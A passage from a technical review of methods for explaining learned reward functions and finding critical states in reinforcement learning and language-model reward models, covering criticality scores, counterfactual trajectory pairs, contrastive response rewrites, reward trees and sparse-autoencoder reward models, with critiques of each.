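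CARL applied this to an agent that answers questions by searching and reading web pages. For example, to find out where an author's husband had studied, the agent had to search for the husband's name, read the results, search again, then open and read a page about him. The runs covered 70 questions and contained 294 states. In more than half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this means that between 20% and 80% of the alternative actions led to success.

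States before the agent searched or opened a page were more critical than those before it read or answered, and the first few states of a run generally mattered more than later ones. Neither pattern was strong enough to replace checking states individually.

Unlike an action gap, this measure counts only actions the policy might take. An agent that always goes east at the junction gets a criticality of zero there, even though it would lose everything by taking a wrong turn. CARL's score finds the states where the agent's own variability affects the result, which suits its purpose of deciding where to train. But anyone using it to find what the agent has already learned to get right would miss states like the junction.

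Resampling takes a lot of computation, so CARL uses entropy as a substitute during training. It treats *high* entropy as the sign of a critical state, which is the opposite of Huang and colleagues' rule. Both rules can be right for their own agents. Huang and colleagues trained theirs to choose randomly where the choice doesn't matter, while a language model may spread its probability over several actions because it is uncertain which is best. Using one kind of agent's entropy rule on the other could therefore select the least important states.

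CARL reports that entropy is statistically significantly higher in high-criticality states than in low-criticality ones (p = 0.002, Cliff's delta = 0.42). Ignoring ties, the high-criticality state has the higher entropy in about 71% of random pairs of one high- and one low-criticality state. Entropy is therefore useful for training but a rather loose guide for choosing a few states to explain. Part of the relationship also follows from the definitions, since a policy that always writes the same action has zero entropy and zero criticality. Entropy can also be high just because the same search can be worded in many ways.

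### Separating the action from what follows

If later steps are random, the outcome can vary after a state where the choice of action makes no difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, saw this in a language model that used software tools. In one group of runs, the model always declined to make a call because the tool it needed was missing, yet the reward was sometimes 0 and sometimes 1.

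Their remedy is to sample twice. They draw several actions at a state, then hold each action fixed and run the continuation several times. The variance of the outcome z splits into two parts:

Var(z) = Var(average outcome of each action) + average of Var(z given the action)

Only the variance between the actions' success probabilities is due to the choice of action. Suppose four equally likely actions succeed with probabilities (0, 0, 1, 1) at one state and (0, ½, ½, 1) at another. Both states have a success rate of 50% and a total variance of 0.25. The choice accounts for all of that variance at the first state but only half at the second, so total variance does not measure how much the choice matters.

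Chen and colleagues tested the selection by training on the states it chose. In tasks where a missing tool becomes available later, their score favoured the response after the tool appears. Training on that response raised success from 14% to 28%, while training on the earlier response lowered it to 9.5%. In a second kind of task, the score favoured the earlier response, but the gain was only about four points. Each comparison run used one training seed, so the large difference in the first kind of task is stronger evidence than the small gain in the second.

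The same approach works within a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step changed the probability of the model's final answer, using 50 fresh completions per step. Steps with a substantial effect were fairly rare. In one geometry problem, two steps proposed checking for an error in similar words. The first didn't change the probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text did much worse than measurement noise alone would explain, so selecting steps by reading them may be unreliable.

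Resampling a reasoning step may produce a sentence that means the same as the old one, which reveals little about whether the old one mattered. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that even then, the original idea may come back a few sentences later, making the step look less important than it is. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting the step as an alternative, because deletion puts the system in a situation it would not have reached by itself.

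### Scoring actions in hindsight

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get similar information from far fewer runs. A language model acts as the agent. After a run, a second prompt asks a language model to read what happened from a given state onwards and write advice about the action taken there. The system adds this advice to the agent's prompt and compares the probability of each action before and after:

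A(s,a) = β [log π′(a|s) − log π₀(a|s)] + a constant for the state

Here π₀ is the original policy, π′ is the policy with the advice, β is a scaling factor, and A is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The system averages A over several runs. A state is critical if π′ differs greatly from π₀, as measured by the KL divergence between them. If the advice raises the probability of going left from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of going right from 0.7 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19.

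A test of the method's accuracy used a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right, which is small enough to compute the true advantages exactly. With about ten runs, the method's estimates were as accurate as those from ordinary averaging of returns over about 1,000 runs. The true scores peaked where the agent picks up the key and at an earlier state, where it should head towards the key but often didn't, and the method found both peaks. A language model that read each of 1,000 runs and named the critical state found only the key. The earlier state was critical because of this agent's mistakes, so it couldn't have been identified from the task alone.

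So this score finds states where the agent needs to change, and a decisive state that the agent already handles well again scores near zero. Its theoretical support is also weaker than it may appear. The paper proves that for any two policies, there is some reward function under which the formula gives an advantage. This would also be true of useless advice, so the theorem can't show that the advantage belongs to the reward the agent was meant to pursue. The evidence for that is the match in the corridor, where the method could go through all four possible actions at every step. An agent that writes its own search queries has no such list of actions, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

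## Selecting pairs that differ in behaviour and reward

An action gap shows that a choice matters, but the viewer still has to imagine what would have happened after a different choice. Someone explaining a learned reward can show that alternative next to the original, with the reward for each. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives straight ahead and receives a reward of 4. The number means little by itself because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. But if the car receives only 2 when it swerves towards the next lane, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane. To tell which, the viewer would need to see another drive in which the car stays close to the other lane without swerving.

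The rewards in such a pair are averages per step. Adding a constant to every reward shifts both averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same even if one run is longer. But the difference still depends on the scale of the rewards, as action gaps do.

It also matters where the pair stops. In the maze, one possible reward function favoured arriving at the goal and another favoured turning east at the junction. Here are the average rewards for two pairs that start at the junction, C:

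| What the rewards favour | C→F against C→D | C→F→G against C→D→E |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the goal | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.95 and 0.2 |
| Turning east at the junction | 1.7 and 0.2 | 0.95 and 0.2 |

The longer pair shows that the route to the goal earns more, but it looks the same under both reward functions, so only the shorter pair can be used to distinguish them. However, potential shaping can turn one function into the other without changing the best policy, so the contrast in the shorter pair may have arisen by chance in training.

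### Six criteria for a good pair

Wehner and colleagues define a counterfactual trajectory explanation as two partial trajectories with their average rewards. Both start in the same state, then follow different actions and earn different averages. They use trajectories rather than altered single states because an altered state might be impossible to reach, and a single state can't show a plan that takes several steps. They show only one alternative for each original trajectory so that the viewer sees more originals.

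The six criteria come from earlier research on counterfactual explanations. In the table, r_o and r_c are the average rewards of the original and the counterfactual, and π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in the starting state.

| Criterion | What they compute | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Absolute value of r_c − r_o | Large |
| Proximity | Distance between the two trajectories | Small |
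| Diversity | Difference from the pairs already shown | Large |
| State importance | −Σ π(a) log π(a) | Large |
| Realisticness | r_c − r_o | Large |
| Sparsity | Number of steps in both trajectories together | Small |

To measure proximity, they match each step of one trajectory with the most similar step of the other and average the distances. They do this in both directions and take the larger result. In their test environment, a gridworld with people to rescue, the distance between two steps is 1.5 times the number of squares between the agent's positions, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus the number of edits needed to turn one list of people's positions into the other. They chose these factors by trying several and judging which fitted their own sense of similarity.

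Diversity is the sum of three terms. The first two compare a pair's length and starting time with those of the three closest earlier pairs. If the pair's alternative is better, the third term is the share of earlier pairs whose alternative was worse, and vice versa.

Wehner and colleagues' printed formula for state importance has the wrong sign. They want to start from states where the policy strongly favours some actions, which means low entropy. They call the score negative entropy, but the formula is entropy itself, which is highest where the policy's action probabilities are most even. If their code follows the formula, it selected high-entropy states instead of the low-entropy ones they intended.

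Realisticness is calculated like validity but without the absolute value. It is meant to favour alternatives that a policy trained on the reward might produce, because such a policy earns high rewards. A counterfactual that earns 2 more than the original scores 2 on both criteria, while one that earns 2 less, as in the car example, scores 2 on validity and −2 on realisticness. The sum therefore favours better alternatives over mistakes the agent avoided, though a viewer could learn just as much from those mistakes. A short alternative can also score well by collecting a reward now and missing larger ones later, which a well-trained policy wouldn't do.

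To combine the criteria, they rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and add them up with weights ω:

ρ = Σ ω_i q_i

Here q_i is the rescaled value of criterion i, and ρ is the quality of the pair. Even with equal weights, some criteria influence the choice more than others. Nearly all candidate pairs are short, so their sparsity scores are similar and seldom affect which pair is chosen. Validity scores vary much more. With random weights, the chosen pair ranked above about 80% of the candidates on validity and 83% on state importance, but only 37% on diversity. Some criteria also conflict, because a large difference in reward usually requires longer and less similar trajectories.

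### Searching every starting state

The selection rule builds a counterfactual from nearly every state in the original run and keeps the pair with the highest ρ, so it needs no separate importance score to choose a starting state. Wehner and colleagues found that trying more starting states improved the final pair, with diminishing returns, while computing time grew in proportion to their number.

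They compared three ways of building the counterfactual:

1. Tree search considers sequences of actions, including a special action that ends the trajectory. Before each move it tries ten continuations at random, computes ρ for the resulting pairs, and takes the action with the best estimate. It ignores actions that the policy would almost never take.
2. Deviate-and-continue samples actions from the policy but rejects any that lead to the same state as in the original. After three such deviations it follows the policy normally, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step.
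3. The random generator picks one starting state and takes random actions, with a 15% chance of stopping at each step.

Each generator produced 1,000 pairs, with a new random set of weights for every pair:

| | Tree search | Deviate-and-continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality ρ | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation of ρ | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
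| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 21 | 20 | 43 |

The weights average 0.5, so a pair perfect on all six criteria would score about 3. Tree search scored clearly highest, but mostly because it finds counterfactuals with higher rewards, which raises realisticness. Deviate-and-continue did slightly better on validity. Making 1,000 pairs took about four hours with tree search and an hour and a half with deviate-and-continue.

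The random generator is a weak baseline because it makes one pair and keeps it, while the other two choose the best of about 70. A fairer control would make a random counterfactual from every starting state and keep the best. At 0.04 seconds each, making 70 would take about three seconds, which is still less than deviate-and-continue takes. Without this control, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from how the counterfactuals are built and how much comes from having many to choose from.

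### A neural network in place of the human

The gridworld represents a burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward is 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained an expert on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs, and learned a reward function from the recordings with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a reward function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a second policy, which learns to imitate the expert. The reward they explained came from demonstrations, not preferences. Creating the pairs requires only a reward function, a policy and an environment that can be reset to earlier states, so the pair method should also work with preference-based training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

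A four-layer neural network, rather than people, learned from 800 pairs of trajectories. Its input for each trajectory was 46 hand-made features, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher, rather than the grid itself. It learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference in reward within each pair. The test measured the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards on 600 unseen pairs, 200 from each generator.

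The network learned most from the tree-search pairs, significantly less from the deviate-and-continue pairs, and much less from the random ones. No correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples, that the features lost information, or that the pairs left out some situations. They also found that the learned reward was noisy, with different values for apparently similar situations.

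The test compares different kinds of pairs but never trains the network on the same number of unpaired trajectories, so it can't show that the contrast itself helped. The test set also favours the two search methods, because two thirds of its pairs were picked by searching. Those pairs tend to be short and to start early in the run, whereas the random pairs are longer and start later.

When linear regression replaced the neural network, deviate-and-continue became the most informative method, ahead of tree search, and the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4. Because the ranking of explanations depended on which artificial learner was used, neither learner can safely stand in for a person.

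### Which criteria helped the network

To find out which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues drew 30 random sets of weights, made 1,000 tree-search pairs with each, and trained the network on them. They then checked whether a higher weight on a criterion went with better predictions. The correlation was strongest for validity, moderate for realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance, and almost zero or slightly negative for sparsity.

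With only 30 sets, a correlation is statistically significant only above about 0.36, so the order of the middle four is unreliable. The best set for predicting differences had weights of 0.98 on both validity and proximity and 0.85 on sparsity, the criterion that seemed not to help. Wehner and colleagues think the high weight on sparsity may be due to chance. For tree search, the worst sets had weights of 0.94 and 0.97 on state importance, which might be due to the misprinted entropy formula or to chance.

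Validity was the most robust criterion across the variations. It also had the strongest association with predicting differences when the pairs came from deviate-and-continue. It still helped the linear model, though realisticness often mattered more for that model.

### Large differences select dramatic cases

A network may learn well from large reward differences simply because they give it a wider range of values to fit. For a person, selecting pairs by the size of the difference has at least two drawbacks.

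Selecting the pair with the largest measured difference in reward favours noise. Suppose 70 candidate pairs have no real difference in reward, but each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured difference will be about 2.6 in size on average. Combining validity with proximity makes this worse, because together they favour trajectories that look alike but receive very different rewards. Such pairs are useful to an auditor looking for erratic rewards, but a viewer who uses the pair to learn what the reward function favours will probably attribute the difference in reward to whatever small change is visible.

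Second, the fault can be that the reward doesn't differ between two behaviours when it should. With the earlier reward function that gives 1 for reaching either the goal or the dead end, the two routes from the junction have the same average reward, 0.5. Showing this pair would expose the fault immediately, but its validity is zero and it doesn't meet the definition of a counterfactual trajectory explanation. Selecting some pairs that differ greatly in behaviour but hardly at all in reward would find such cases.

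A viewer could also choose the contrast. Saulières describes methods for explaining an agent's behaviour in which the user proposes a different action and the system shows what would have followed. A viewer who asks about the dead end would see that it gives as much reward as the goal. But this works only if the viewer thinks of the right question.

Wehner and colleagues accept that people may need different weights. A network can process dozens of features at once, but a person can compare only a few, so short and simple pairs probably matter more to people than to the network. A person also won't study 800 examples. Evidence from other fields suggests that the standard criteria fit people only loosely. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers chose which counterfactuals they preferred for a classifier's decisions. Their choices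 matched the proximity criterion in only 64% of cases, though the explanations people prefer aren't necessarily the ones they understand best.

Contrasts can help people understand an agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants saw an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action they wanted, and this significantly improved their ability to find what in the environment had caused a failure. The study explained policies, not learned rewards. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

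### Rewriting a response

For text, a language model can write an alternative, so there is no need to search an environment for one. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start from two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher. GPT-4o then makes the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring one better on one attribute at a time, from a fixed list of 15 that includes harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words and then rewrites the response around them, which keeps the new text close to the old.

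A rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the order of the two scores, and a semifactual if the order stays the same. Semifactuals are also worth showing because they cover cases that the validity criterion misses. For example, if a rewrite makes a response much more harmful and that response still scores higher than the other, the reward model's scores may not account for harm.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models and three datasets. The method found a counterfactual for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness, and 33% of those in a dataset with much longer responses. Two methods that rewrote responses without the list of attributes never got above 26%, mainly because they rarely improved the losing response enough to make it win.

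To summarise a reward model, they count how often rewriting a response along each attribute reverses which of the two responses scores higher. This flip rate also depends on how far apart the scores were to begin with. If a rewrite lowers the higher score by 1, it reverses the order when the responses were 0.5 apart but not when they were 3 apart. Flip rates can therefore differ between datasets even if the attribute always has the same effect. One result does support the measure. Harmlessness and related attributes stood out in the harmlessness dataset only for the one model of the three that was trained on it.

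Jiang and colleagues also have a rule that selects a typical comparison to show rather than a dramatic one. For each comparison, they rank the 15 attributes by how far the rewrites moved the scores. They then pick the comparison whose ranking best matches the ranking by flip rate over the whole dataset.

For one model, the rule selected a question about betting on dog fights. The reward model correctly scored a response that avoided the question above one that engaged with it, but making the evasive response rude raised its score. To check how common this was, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 comparisons in which the rewriting had inserted "the hell" into a response such as "What do you mean?" The rude version got the higher score in 51% to 75% of cases with the three small models, and in 30% and 15% with two larger models that were among the best at the time.

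### Side effects of rewriting

Rewriting a text to change one feature usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to switch the first letter between a vowel and a consonant, which shouldn't affect the reward. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews for starting with a vowel.

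The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the review also scored −5.6, so the effect of the vowel disappears. The correction works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and they simply add to the score. It estimates an average over many responses, so it can supplement a single example but not replace it. But anyone who shows a rewritten response as an explanation could use the same check to see whether the stated change caused the difference in score.

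### Testing a proposed reason

With a fixed list of attributes, an explanation can't name anything that isn't on the list. RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, has no such list. Its test of adding and removing a proposed feature is part of a longer procedure:

1. The explainer reads the prompt and both responses, knows which scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviour that might account for it, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."
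2. A second language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or weaker in the other. It also copies out a few short phrases as evidence.
3. A rewriting model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response and adds it to the lower-scoring one. It has instructions to edit around those phrases and leave everything else alone, including mistakes.
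4. The reward model scores both edited responses. The proposed reason passes if the removal lowers the score and the addition raises it, by any amount.

He et al. first trained the explainer to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. They then had it propose reasons for 4,000 more pairs, tested those reasons, and trained it to favour the ones that passed. The trained explainer can explain a new pair without any rewriting, whereas Jiang et al.'s method has to rewrite both responses for every attribute for each new pair.

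The evaluation used 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both tests, with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the explainer:

| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 32% | 27% | 38% |
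| Explainer after training on test results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

The gains over GPT-4o and Jiang and colleagues' list are statistically significant on RM-Mistral, where He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. But the comparison with Jiang and colleagues is not quite fair. GPT-4o picked three attributes from their list for each pair, and a broad label such as "clarity" often applies to both responses, so such a label may fail at the second step. Jiang and colleagues also designed their method to show how scores change with different rewrites, rather than to name the reason for a gap.

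The tests are also fairly easy to pass. Edits that changed the score at random would pass each test half the time and both a quarter of the time. The chance level is probably lower, because reasons rejected at the second step seem to count as failures, but some of the passes must be luck. Requiring both tests does help against side effects. If the rewriting model always tidied the text and so raised the score, the addition would pass its test but the removal would not.

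Some edits still have side effects. In one example, the proposed reason was that the better response asked which type of wave the user meant. The edit that added this clarifying question to the weaker response also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and raised the weaker response's score by 2.5. Removing the clarifying question from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3.

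Another example shows what the pass rate leaves out. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One response worked through the steps and arrived at 24, with a score of 4.81. The other just gave 4 and scored 2.39. Both are wrong, since v is −1. All three proposed reasons passed:

| Proposed reason | Change when added | Change when removed | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the solution step by step | +1.31 | −3.59 | 1.23 |
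| Restates the equation first | +0.72 | −0.47 | 4.34 |
| Simplifies each step before the next | +0.80 | −1.00 | 3.81 |

Removing the step-by-step explanation is the only edit that brings the score below 2.39. By Jiang and colleagues' definition, that edit is a counterfactual and the other two removals are semifactuals. A reader who sees all three reasons marked as passed would miss this difference, so printing the change in score beside each reason would be better. The example also shows that a reason can be faithful to the reward model and still describe a fault in it, because the model raised the score for laying out steps that led to a wrong answer.

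He and colleagues looked for such faults with a stricter selection rule. From 50 pairs per reward model, they kept a reason only if it passed both tests and the reward model's choice disagreed with the human one. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining reasons. To test whether the resulting list was useful, they added the suspect behaviours to responses that people had rejected and retrained the reward models to keep scoring those responses lower. On a benchmark of ways to exploit reward models, accuracy rose from 70% to 78% for FsfairX and from 70% to 79% for RM-Mistral. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 75% for FsfairX and 76% for RM-Mistral. Skywork started at 77% and gained one point from the targeted data, which was barely better than the ordinary data.

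## Reward models designed to be read without picked examples

The selection rules described so far all assume a reward model too large to inspect in full. If the model fitted on one page, a reader could check all of it without anyone selecting examples. Some researchers have built such models, and others rewrite an existing reward to make it easier to read.

### Growing a reward tree

A decision tree sorts each step of behaviour with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of the goal. The tests end at a leaf. In a reward tree, each leaf has a single reward, which every step that lands there receives. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, grow these trees from choices between whole runs:

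1. They give each run a score, so that the differences between scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible.
2. They divide each run's score equally among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps in it.
3. They try every possible test on every leaf and add the one that most reduces the variation of the shares within leaves. They repeat this up to a size limit.
4. They remove tests one by one and keep the tree with the best balance between fitting the choices and having few leaves.

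Take two runs through the maze, A→B→C→F→G and A→B→C→D→E, and suppose the first stage scores them 4 and 0. Both have four steps, so the shares are 1 per step in the good run and 0 in the bad one. If the tests can use the position of the square the agent enters, the tree grows to three leaves:

| Leaf | Squares entered | Shares | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of the corridor | D, E | 0, 0 | 0 |
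| In the corridor, no further east than C | B and C, in both runs | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| In the corridor, east of C | F, G | 1, 1 | 1 |

Growth stops here because B and C each have one share of 1 and one of 0, so separating them gains nothing.

A leaf's reward is therefore the average quality of the runs that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. It doesn't measure what the steps contributed. Entering F earns as much as entering the goal, G, because the only run that reached F went on to G. If runs had a fixed length, an agent trained on this tree would have no reason to leave F for G.

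Bewley and Lecue ran into this problem in a maze where the agent had to reach food. Most recorded runs that got to the upper third of the maze went on to the food, and the reward tree learned from people's choices covered the whole upper third with a single leaf that gave a large positive reward. The trained agent solved most of the maze but didn't go on to the food.

### A fault in plain sight

Another task was to drive a simulated car to a goal. This is the entire reward function the method learned from the choices of 62 people. Bearings are in radians, where 0 means the goal is straight ahead and ±3.14 means it is directly behind.

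| Distance to goal | Further tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.16 | – | 0.61 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | – | 0.05 |
| Over 5.84 | More than 1.68 above the start on the map | −0.57 |
| Over 5.84 | More than 1.64 below the start | −0.46 |
| Over 5.84 | Between these lines, bearing under −2.15 | 0.15 |
| Over 5.84 | Between these lines, bearing −2.15 to −0.68 | −0.41 |
| Over 5.84 | Between these lines, bearing −0.68 to 2.18 | −0.05 |
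| Over 5.84 | Between these lines, bearing over 2.18 | 0.25 |

The first two rows make sense. The others reward the car for staying in a narrow corridor while facing away from the goal. The car always starts facing right, so in most of the recorded runs that reached the goal, it drove straight ahead. The tree therefore rewards behavior that was correlated with success but did not cause it.

The tree also lets a reader describe a whole run without sampling from it. In one late run, the car spent 104 steps in the first leaf, 39 in the second and 57 in the seventh, for a total reward of about 63. In another, it spent all 200 steps in the last leaf, driving away from the goal, for a total of about 51. Driving away received about four fifths as much reward as the successful run, which helps explain why the agent never fully stopped doing it.

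Bewley and Lecue examined this tree because plots of the agent's runs had already shown that something was wrong. But anyone reading the table could have found the fault without guessing which states to look at.

How well agents learned from the trees depended on where the labels came from. Each experiment used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time. With labels generated from the true reward, the agents matched an agent trained directly on that reward in two of four tasks and did slightly worse in the others. With labels from people, they did nearly as well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed at the maze and the car.

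### Whether trees scale

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. They also changed the third stage so that it adds the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices. The table gives the median regret over ten repeats, with 1,000 program-generated labels in each. A regret of 0 means agents did as well as with the true reward, and 1 means they did no better than a random policy.

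| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chase another aircraft | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Approach a runway | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The trees had around 20 leaves and lost a little performance on every task. They lost most on formation flying, where the true reward is a simple weighted sum, probably because a tree can only approximate a linear function in constant steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the loss shrinks as the true reward becomes more irregular, though three tasks are too few to tell.

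The usual objection is that trees don't work with high-dimensional inputs. In an Atari game, testing whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold reveals almost nothing about the state of play. Bewley and colleagues call their tasks high-dimensional, and a transition does consist of 78 numbers, but they instead gave the tree 30 quantities they had designed with the help of engineers, such as altitude and distance to the other aircraft. These included everything the true reward depended on.

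The experiment addresses the objection well when an expert can list the quantities that matter, but it doesn't address the objection for images or free text. Making the list is also a kind of selection, because the tree can't show that a reward depends on something nobody listed.

Within that list, a tree can show what a reward model leaves out, which picked examples seldom do. In the chasing task, the true reward favours a distance of 20, but the smallest distance in any of the tree's tests is 43.3, so a reader can see that no test separates the ideal distance from a collision course. Reading the tests in the same way would reveal a reward function that treats the maze's goal and dead end alike.

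Examples are needed again when someone asks why a leaf has its reward. One leaf in the chasing task covers flight below the safe altitude of 50. It contains 30 steps from four runs, and 49 of the recorded choices compare a run that entered it with a run that entered the neighbouring leaf. All 49 went against the low-flying run. Bewley and colleagues suggest highlighting the more telling of these choices, which would again require a selection rule. Selection is a much smaller problem here, because the full set is short enough to list and the unanimous result already explains most of why the leaf has its reward.

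### Rewriting a reward

A learned reward may look complicated only because of how it distributes reward across steps. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for an equivalent reward that is easier to read. They treat two rewards as equivalent if potential shaping turns one into the other, which preserves the ranking of policies in any environment. They adjust the potential Φ to minimise quantities such as the average absolute reward or the average absolute change in reward from one step to the next. These work much like Zhang and Kashima's sparsity and smoothness penalties.

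More reward functions can count as equivalent if the environment will never change. Suppose going east on ice leads to one of two squares with equal probability, and the reward is 2 for one square and 0 for the other. Replacing both rewards with 1 leaves the best policy unchanged. The new reward function is simpler, but it hides the original preference for one square and could give the wrong policy if the ice melted.

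In a 10-by-10 gridworld, Jenner and Gleave could plot the reward of every possible transition, so they didn't have to choose which ones to show. When they disguised a simple reward with shaping, the search recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from program-generated preferences still looked very noisy after the search, though the goal tended to stand out more. They conclude that the learned reward contained real errors and was not just a shaped version of the true one.

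Their second environment, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted rewards along expert runs and minimised the cost on transitions from the same source. Using only expert runs can hide the information the reader needs. In the maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching G, let Φ be the value of each square under the best policy. Every step the expert takes then earns 0, so the plot along its route is a flat line, even though both costs are at their minimum and the reward is exactly equivalent to the original. The informative rewards are now on steps the expert never takes, such as C→D, which earns −0.9.

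Jenner and Gleave's plots did not go flat, perhaps because the small networks they used for Φ could not cancel every reward. Including mistakes in the runs would make flat plots less likely. They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the original may not behave as one would expect from the readable version.

### Scores on named concepts

For text, one approach is to fix a list of readable concepts and force the reward to depend on them alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten, including correctness, coherence, verbosity and safety. One part of the model scores a response on each concept, and another reads the prompt and sets the weights:

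r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Correctness might get a large weight for a maths question and a small one for a poem. A reader can see all ten scores and weights behind any reward.

The model has to learn what the concepts mean from labels that record which of two responses is better on a given concept. Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues request the labels with the highest expected information gain. This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, taken over plausible versions of the model. (Their printed formula has the two terms the wrong way round.)

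The rule favors comparisons where a label could settle a disagreement between versions. Suppose two versions put the probability that the first response is more coherent at 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information. If both versions say 0.5, the label provides no information by this measure, even though the outcome is just as uncertain.

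With this rule, the model's accuracy on concepts rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, while its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. But GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so the result can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain what people prefer.

### Sparse autoencoders inside the reward model

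Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, let the model find its own features. Their system, SARM, works in three steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity halfway through a language model at the end of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this gives 65,536 features, of which only the 192 most active count for any input.
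2. They discard the later layers and attach one weight to each feature.
3. They train the weights and the earlier layers on ordinary preference data, with the autoencoder frozen.

SARM computes the reward by multiplying each feature's activation by its weight and adding the results. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model from the same Llama family with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

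A later comparison was less favourable to SARM. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, measured 75.7% accuracy for SARM on held-out preferences and 83.5% for a plain scoring layer. However, the plain layer had the advantage of being built on a network already trained as a reward model.

*SparseRM* (2025) keeps only the feature directions relevant to preferences and trains a single-layer scorer on them. The paper presents this as a way to build a reward model with few parameters and limited preference data.

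### Naming a feature takes examples

Readers can't interpret a sum of 192 numbered features until the features have names. To name them, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what those passages had in common. Features that rarely activate remain unnamed, though they can still affect a reward.

Some feature names fit their published examples only loosely. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations, but one of the feature's three sample passages just invites the user to ask further questions. The passages for a feature called "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases. GPT-4o reported no significant deviations from the theme in either case.

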